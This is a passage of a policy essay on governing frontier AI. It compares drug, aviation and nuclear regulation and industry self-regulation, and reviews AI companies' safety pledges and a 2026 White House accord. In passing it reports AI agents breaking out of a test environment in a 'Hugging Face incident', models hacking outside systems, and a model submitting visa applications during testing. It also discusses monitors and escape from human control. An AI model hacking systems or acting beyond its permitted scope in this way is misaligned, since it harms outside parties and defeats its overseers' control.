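Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mostly about high drug prices and misleading advertising. Thalidomide gave him the votes for a much stronger law, and both houses of Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. The law required companies to prove with well-controlled clinical studies that a drug worked. It also ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA's permission, and it gave the FDA control over human trials.

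Two of these changes are directly relevant to AI. A review period needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer runs out of time, and Hassabis's 30-day review would be much weaker if developers could release their models on day 31 even when the review was unfinished. The American thalidomide cases, like the Hugging Face incident, came from a product that was not yet on sale, and Congress responded by regulating drug trials as well as sales.

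Agreement between countries took much longer. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what became the International Council for Harmonisation, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests for each market. It has since agreed on test methods and on a common format for applications, but each regulator still makes its own decision about each drug. AI regulators could likewise share tests long before any of them was willing to accept another's decisions.

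### What the 1962 drug law cost

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs containing a chemical that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To work out how much of this was due to the law, Peltzman used data from before the law to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market. It predicted about 41 a year for the later period as well, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He then compared the value of the lost drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the law's net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

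Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that this method attributes to regulation everything the model cannot explain. The discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easiest opportunities. Thalidomide would have made doctors and companies more cautious under any law. Advances in toxicology also made testing more thorough and more expensive, and companies might have adopted the new methods anyway to avoid lawsuits.

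Comparing America with Britain provides a partial check, because many of these changes affected Britain too. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If Britain shows what would have happened without the American law, the law reduced new drugs by about 54%. Peltzman's model puts the reduction at 66% for those later years. He thinks the British comparison underestimates the effect, since British companies also sold to Americans and had to meet American rules. Both estimates make it hard to believe that the law had no effect.

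The FDA also replied that the drugs that disappeared were mostly unimportant, but the evidence for this is weak. Grabowski and colleagues point out that recently introduced drugs fell from 20% of drug sales in 1961 to 5.5% in 1971, which suggests that the market lost drugs people wanted. Experts whose ratings Peltzman collected also classed fewer than one in ten new drugs as ineffective, both before and after the law.

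Still, his 5–10% leaves out any gains in safety, which he treated separately. It is also an estimate for the 1962 law, whereas Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 law. Under that earlier law, companies had to prove safety but not effectiveness, and they were introducing about 40 new drugs a year. The main AI proposals would also require only proof of safety, so the 1938 law is the better guide to their cost, although it allowed much weaker safety evidence than they would.

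Delaying a good drug also harms patients, but they are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad drug. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Amodei also complains about delays in medicine, saying that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. An AI standard that delayed a useful medical model by a year would similarly harm patients whom nobody could identify.

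### Aircraft and the regulators of other countries

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the US government power to license pilots and certify aircraft. The main tool is still the type certificate, by which the regulator approves a design after analysis, ground tests and test flights. The manufacturer must then show that it can build every aircraft to that design, and each aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress created in 1958 after a series of mid-air collisions, runs the system today.

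Aircraft cross borders, so countries needed to trust one another's certificates. In December 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, which led to the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a United Nations agency. The organisation sets minimum standards for matters such as aircraft design and pilot licences. A country that cannot meet a standard must notify the organisation of the difference. Countries must recognise one another's certificates if those certificates meet the minimum standards.

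The organisation has no power to ground an airline, and for decades some governments signed up to standards they barely enforced. The United States began to put pressure on them after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, killing 73 people. Since 1992, the FAA has assessed whether other countries' regulators meet the international standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights as their own.

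The FAA took away Mexico's top safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not expand in the United States, their most important foreign market, until Mexico had reformed its aviation law and agency and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. This system works well because the FAA only has to assess one regulator per country, and because airlines that lose money from a downgrade have a strong reason to lobby their own government for better oversight. For AI, the equivalent pressure would come from restricting access to the American market or computing power, though this would not affect a developer that wants neither.

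Formal rules only partly explain why flying became so safe. In 1997 American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. They studied past accidents, estimated how many each possible fix would have prevented, and voluntarily adopted the best fixes. By 2008 the risk had fallen by 83%, though new aircraft and new regulations also contributed. The team could choose its fixes well only because it had many accidents to study and the same causes, such as pilots flying into hillsides they could not see, kept recurring.

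### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification. They work for the company but are supposed to represent the regulator. The arrangement had a good safety record until two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from a maximum of 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA officials did not understand how powerful MCAS had become, and pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

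In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and described the result as catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it.

Commercial pressure made matters worse. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and had promised customers that pilots of the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training. The FAA also certified the MAX as a change to a design it had first approved in 1967, so it focused much of its review on what was new. Emphasising MCAS would have drawn attention to a new feature that might require more training.

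China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. The aircraft did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020. Congress then restricted the FAA's power to delegate. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts for it, and it may not delegate certain findings about critical systems until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

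### Would an FAA for AI work?

Amodei chose aviation because aircraft, like cars and drugs, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would accept a government agency that tests AI models itself, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private evaluators would improve on Boeing's arrangement because they would not work for the company under review. But the FAA failed partly because it no longer understood what it had delegated, and an AI regulator would find that problem harder to avoid because AI companies pay extremely well for the people who could check the evaluators' work.

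The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Heron would be obsolete long before then, so an AI regulator would have to work in weeks. The obvious shortcut is to review only how a new model differs from one that has already passed. The EU Code already takes this approach when it exempts similar models from independent evaluation. The risk, as with the MAX, is that small changes to a familiar design can interact in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator examines. A modest amount of extra training can also change an AI model's behaviour across many tasks at once, which makes such reviews harder.

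AI developers have little of the design evidence that supports an aircraft's approval, so a type certificate for Heron would rest mostly on tests. A regulator could partly make up for the missing evidence by approving a model for limited uses at first and monitoring it closely, much as drug regulators require companies to keep reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale.

Amodei's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a model's deployment. The FAA goes further by also regulating prototypes, which need a special certificate before they can fly and must be tested over open water or sparsely populated areas. An AI regulator with similar powers would have had authority over the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. It could have required OpenAI to show that its test environment was properly sealed before the agents started work.

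Learning from accidents is the part of the aviation model that the AI industry could adopt most quickly. Developers already have plenty of small failures to study, and every company can learn from them if investigators can publish what went wrong. But small failures may reveal little about the worst ones. The aviation industry survives a crash and can fix the fault, while a sufficiently capable AI system that escaped human control might leave nobody able to do so.

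Amodei accepts that aviation may not be the right model for long. He writes that the most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules. He would prepare for those rules but not write them yet, because he thinks rules written too early tend to miss the real danger. That is a reasonable worry, but Congress took 14 years to fix the steamboat law and 24 to end the automatic approval of drugs. If AI is moving as fast as Amodei thinks, it would be safer to draft the stricter rules now and specify which test results would bring them into force, even if some of the rules might need correcting later.

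## When has an industry managed to police itself?

The American nuclear power industry has come closest to policing itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, which then became much more reliable. The chemical industry's self-regulation program had no inspections or penalties, and its members cut pollution more slowly than companies that had not joined. American stockbrokers belong to a private body that can fine and expel them, though critics consider it too lenient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a similar body for AI that could write rules long before Congress does.

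### Three Mile Island and the nuclear institute

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of one of its reactors. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the owner lost the reactor and the industry lost much of the public's trust. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Operators there made the same mistake but corrected it in time, and nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

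President Carter's panel on the Three Mile Island accident recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the plants' owners pay for. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, inspect each plant, brief the chief executive and give the plant a numerical grade. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives hear one another's at a private conference. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, attributes its success partly to the pressure this puts on executives and to the effect of its assessments on insurance rates. He also says that it deals only with nuclear safety and stays independent of its members and the regulator.

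The title of Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes why owners agreed to all this. Another accident at the worst-run plant might have ended nuclear power in the United States, so every owner had a stake in how the others behaved. The Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. In 1979 the law capped each owner's share at $5 million per reactor, so Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of the institute than of the government regulator, exaggerates when he calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". Insurance probably mattered more as a way of making membership compulsory. Devanney writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

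The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants. In March 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In January 1988, with the plant still shut, the institute's president sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top two executives soon left. Pressure from other chief executives worked only once the shutdown was costing the owner money every day.

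### How much credit does the institute deserve?

In 1980, American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By 2000, the figure was about 88%, and unplanned emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. Rees considers self-regulation a surprising success. Wolak and Taylor, economists who compared how the nuclear and financial industries manage risk, also credit the institute's thorough monitoring and strong incentives with part of the improvement.

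But these figures cannot show how much the institute contributed, because every American plant joined it, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and in the 1990s electricity markets began to open to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep reactors running. High output is also not the same as safety, although a plant that rarely has to shut down in an emergency is probably well run.

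Some critics thought the institute had weakened the regulator. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The group also repeats a warning of about an even chance of another severe accident within 20 years. No American reactor has melted down since, but there was a close call in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. Workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had grown for years without the institute or the NRC catching it.

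The institute probably made plants safer, but it worked alongside government regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the White House commission on the disaster, raised the idea of a similar institute for oil companies. According to Claims Journal, he wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

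Chemical companies had a similar reason to cooperate. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

The chemical industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox describe the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The association's roughly 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output, had to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not specify results. For example, each company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose by how much, and might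 have complied by using less office paper.

Companies also assessed their own progress. The chief executive signed the report, and nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox examined whether shame, shared values and the exchange of good ideas could make up for the lack of penalties. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that factories release, to compare members with other chemical companies before and after the programme began. They adjusted for differences in plant size and the kind of chemicals produced.

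King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that members polluted more than comparable non-members and were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly. Members might have polluted more only because companies with a pollution problem had more reason to join. But that does not easily explain their slower progress, since dirtier plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make.

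The study suggests that such a programme can fail in two ways. Bad performers may join to improve their image, and members that nobody inspects may do the paperwork but skip the expensive part. Both problems are worse if the programme makes all its members look alike, because the public can no longer tell which companies to pressure.

### What changed after outside certification?

The association responded to the criticism by replacing the codes with a new management system, introducing a way to discipline members, and, from 2005, requiring outside auditors to certify them. Quality Digest reports that members argued fiercely over outside certification. The share of the programme's requirements that went beyond regulations had already fallen from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

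King thought the reforms were helping, but two later studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compares how emissions changed at members' plants and at other plants once certification became compulsory. On average, certification had no detectable effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

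Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. Plants release chemicals all the time, however, so the emissions result is harder to dismiss. One likely reason for it is that the auditors certified how a company managed pollution rather than how much pollution it produced. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI companies has the same weakness.

### FINRA and the stockbrokers

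The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much stronger formal powers. It is a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, licenses their staff, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Members' fees fund it. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to belong, so expulsion puts it out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

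Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, as saying that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. FINRA can label a high-risk firm "restricted" to warn investors. It did not use the label in the first year after it gained this power, though a consultancy that advises lawyers in investor disputes identified at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it.

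In 1996, the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market who had coordinated their prices at investors' expense. The association had to spend another $100 million on enforcement and give outsiders at least half the seats on its board. It had been protecting its members, and it changed because a government agency had power over it.

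### The conditions for success

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before 2005 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Yes, badly | Yes, through public opinion | Somewhat |
| Who inspects? | The institute, with staff from other plants | Nobody from outside | FINRA's own examiners |
| What happens to offenders? | Bad grades, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Very little | Fines or expulsion |
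| Can a firm stay out? | Hardly, because of insurance | Yes | Not if it deals with the public |
| Which regulator stands behind it? | The NRC, which can close a plant | None for the codes | The SEC |

Chemical companies also suffered for one another's accidents, so shared damage cannot be enough to make self-regulation work. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a failure hurts the whole industry, each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. Shared damage gives companies a reason to found a self-regulatory body, but the body needs inspections and penalties to stop its members from cheating.

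FINRA has inspections, penalties and compulsory membership, but its members still treat some fines as a business expense. Part of the reason may be that a broker loses little when a rival cheats clients, and may even gain those clients. Nuclear plant owners had an advantage that the table leaves out. In 1979, most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could lend each other engineers and share embarrassing mistakes without losing business.

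AI developers compete fiercely, which makes them more like brokers. Their inspectors would have to be independent, because sending a Google engineer to inspect OpenAI would expose trade secrets. But it helps that there are few frontier developers, since a large company in a small group may gain enough from the industry's good reputation to do more than its share.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

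Hassabis proposed the AI body in an essay in July 2026. He told Axios that he wanted its board to have a majority of independent members and answer to the US government, and that he hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. Under his plan, the body would first develop tests with the developers. Later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The tests would change perhaps every three months.

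For a while the government seemed likely to take part. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report from July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI self-regulatory body supervised by the SEC. The SEC was an odd choice for AI, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies.

The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li Jia (李佳), Wallstreetcn) attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

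OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to set up an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

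According to Li, it would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. No report of a launch had appeared by early December.

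### How does the plan measure up?

Inspection looks like the strongest part of the plan. Responsible Care took 16 years to require outside auditors, while the AI body would have them from the start. The body's founders had not decided whether it should also test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but members of the working group doubt that it has the resources for the job. Since certification did so little for chemical plants, the auditors would need to measure what models do as well as check whether a company has the right procedures.

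An accident at one AI company can hurt the whole industry, though not every company equally. OpenAI's models caused the Hugging Face incident, but it led to calls for rules on every frontier developer. However, customers who stop trusting one company's model can switch to another's within minutes, so a company can also gain customers from a rival's accident. The companies will have the strongest reason to police one another if they expect the next accident to bring restrictions on all of them.

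*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies have not yet set out any enforcement powers for the body. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless someone also requires the companies to fix what the testers find. Even without government help, the body could publish the name of any member that fails, but joint punishments are riskier because of competition law.

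Membership is undecided too. Li reports that the first round of assessments will probably not cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, though later rounds could if their models reach the threshold. A founding member that disliked its assessment could presumably leave. Nuclear plants could not leave because they needed insurance, but AI developers do not yet depend on anything comparable that the body could withhold.

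The loss of the government's role is the most serious problem, because a regulator could both compel companies to comply and penalize those that don't. At the end of September, Trump hosted the heads of the leading technology companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms on offer as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

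The government can still frighten developers, as it did in June when it froze Anthropic's models. But that order had nothing to do with an agreed standard, so a company could not have protected itself by meeting one. For the threat to work as it did at nuclear plants, officials would have to announce that a failed assessment will lead to a government inspection. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts that a voluntary start may be practical, but he told Kahn's readers in July that a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules is missing.

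### Would it entrench its founders?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, disputes who should write the rules, who should have a say in them and whom they would protect. Some people in the industry have the same worry about open-weight developers, according to Li. Three companies could set requirements that they already meet.

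Besides pointing to the exemption for models below the frontier, Hassabis replies that any organisation could join by building a good enough model and that open-source representatives would sit on the board. He also expects companies to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. The arrangement would also begin differently from a typical cartel if the first round leaves out Meta and most open-weight developers, because the founders would bear the first costs themselves.

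The reply is less convincing about who writes the rules. Companies that join in 2028 will have to follow definitions and tests that their largest competitors helped to draft in 2026. The founders could also capture the body less visibly, by keeping the rules so weak that no founder ever has to delay a model. Gomez's complaint does not cover this kind of leniency, but Nasdaq's dealers benefited from it for years.

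An independent majority on the board would help with both problems, though less if the founders could cut off the board's funding after a decision they disliked. The founders could commit several years of funding in advance and give up any say over individual assessments. Cohere and other likely future members could help draft the rules before they have to follow them, and an outside panel could hear their appeals.

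## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

AI developers have mostly kept their promises to publish something or run a test, but by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether they have kept other promises, such as protecting model weights from theft. The main promises to governments date from 2023, 2024 and 2026, and none carries a penalty for breaking it.

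### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts
- share information about risks with governments, researchers and one another
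- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
- help outsiders find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on major problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies promised to start immediately and to continue until regulations covered the same issues. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". An executive order on AI followed that October, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The commitments remained in place, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

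The promises also had gaps. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so a new model that only matched GPT-4 was exempt. The September version closed that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own previous best. But in both versions, the promise to test models applied only to public releases, so it did not cover models that a company used only in-house.

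### How well did companies keep the 2023 promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found good enough evidence. Two of the researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

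The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Every company described what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Far fewer had anything to show on the less marketable promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies work out at 17%.)

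A zero means the researchers found no evidence of compliance, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in detail. The scoring was also generous in places. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no images or audio to watermark. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but it was unclear whether members shared anything about risks there. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

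It is also unclear from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. But the first group included most of the leading developers, which may have been testing their models and writing safety reports anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it regardless.

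### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Most of the big American developers signed, including xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. So did companies from other countries, such as Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China.

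Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not stay below the thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them, and it faced no penalty beyond embarrassment for missing the deadline or ignoring its framework.

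At least 12 of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul have published a safety policy, since METR's comparison of these policies covers 12 companies, all of them signatories. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai still had no published framework and still urged Mistral to publish a full one.

OpenAI had already published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before the deadline. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, the company's progress report for the Paris summit, described the rules then in force. OpenAI rated the danger a model still posed after safeguards. It could release the model only if the rating was "medium" or below, and could continue developing it only if the rating was "high" or below.

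That is much clearer than most promises, because anyone who knew a model's rating could tell whether OpenAI had followed the rule. But OpenAI assigned the ratings itself. Its Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations to the company's leaders, although a board committee could delay a release. In the same report, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, including its risk thresholds, later that year.

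### Why companies weakened their pledges to pause

OpenAI's revised framework, published in April 2025, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covered, and said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its rules for users.

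Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute reports that version 3.0 of the policy retreated from this commitment, and that Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The usual reason, which Anthropic gave in a June 2026 statement, is that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead.

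A single company can reasonably worry about this. But if every developer may loosen its rules when another does, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. It would be more useful for a developer to promise to pause whenever its main rivals agree to do the same and let outsiders check. That promise would put it at little disadvantage if its rivals refused, and would make agreement easier if they were willing.

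A company can revise its policy in good faith, since the first versions were partly guesswork about models that did not exist yet. Relaxing a rule just as one of its models is about to break it is more suspicious. The index's reviewers accuse the four companies of "moving goalposts". The same four also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

OpenAI's recent conduct shows that a revised promise can still influence what a company does. OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August 2026 because its framework required it to, and in late September it halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns. But Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A pledge to stop at a threshold has little effect if a company's leaders discount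 evidence that a model is approaching it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 appeal for a six-month pause, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers examined nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June, mostly published material and a survey of the companies. The overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas are shown here. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

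| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. The top three got their best grade of the six areas in information sharing and their worst in existential safety. A company can publish a report whenever it decides to, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a much more capable model.

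Companies that disclose little also get lower grades, whether or not they are less safe. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the bottom five, did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose business users can add their own safeguards. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, though it might well have ranked the companies similarly.

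A bigger limitation is that published material reveals little about daily operations. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. Yet one of its teams had noticed warning signs of the Hugging Face attack before the reviewers stopped collecting evidence. Reviewers could not have learned of those signs from OpenAI's public documents. Finding such problems would take people inside the company, such as embedded evaluators.

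### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but that neither company signed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote the draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Both men had reportedly helped to stall the executive order on a self-regulatory body by opposing it.

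The Accord runs to fewer than 400 words, by the count in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent models from hacking into other systems "in unintended ways".
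2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

At Alder, the invented company from earlier, the first layer would include the monitor that watches Heron. The internal team might test the monitor with hidden examples of misbehaviour, and the auditor would run its own version of the test. The board committee would see both results and could ask why if the auditor's was much worse.

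This design is sensible because bad news can reach leadership in more than one way. The Accord also covers training, which the 2023 testing promise did not. But the Accord does not specify what share of misbehaviour a monitor must catch, or require the board to stop anything.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the signatories face no penalty for breaking it. On the same day, he promised that the government would not support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies had already taken or promised some of the measures.

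### Deadlines for the Accord

The Accord originally had no timetable. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October, it had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

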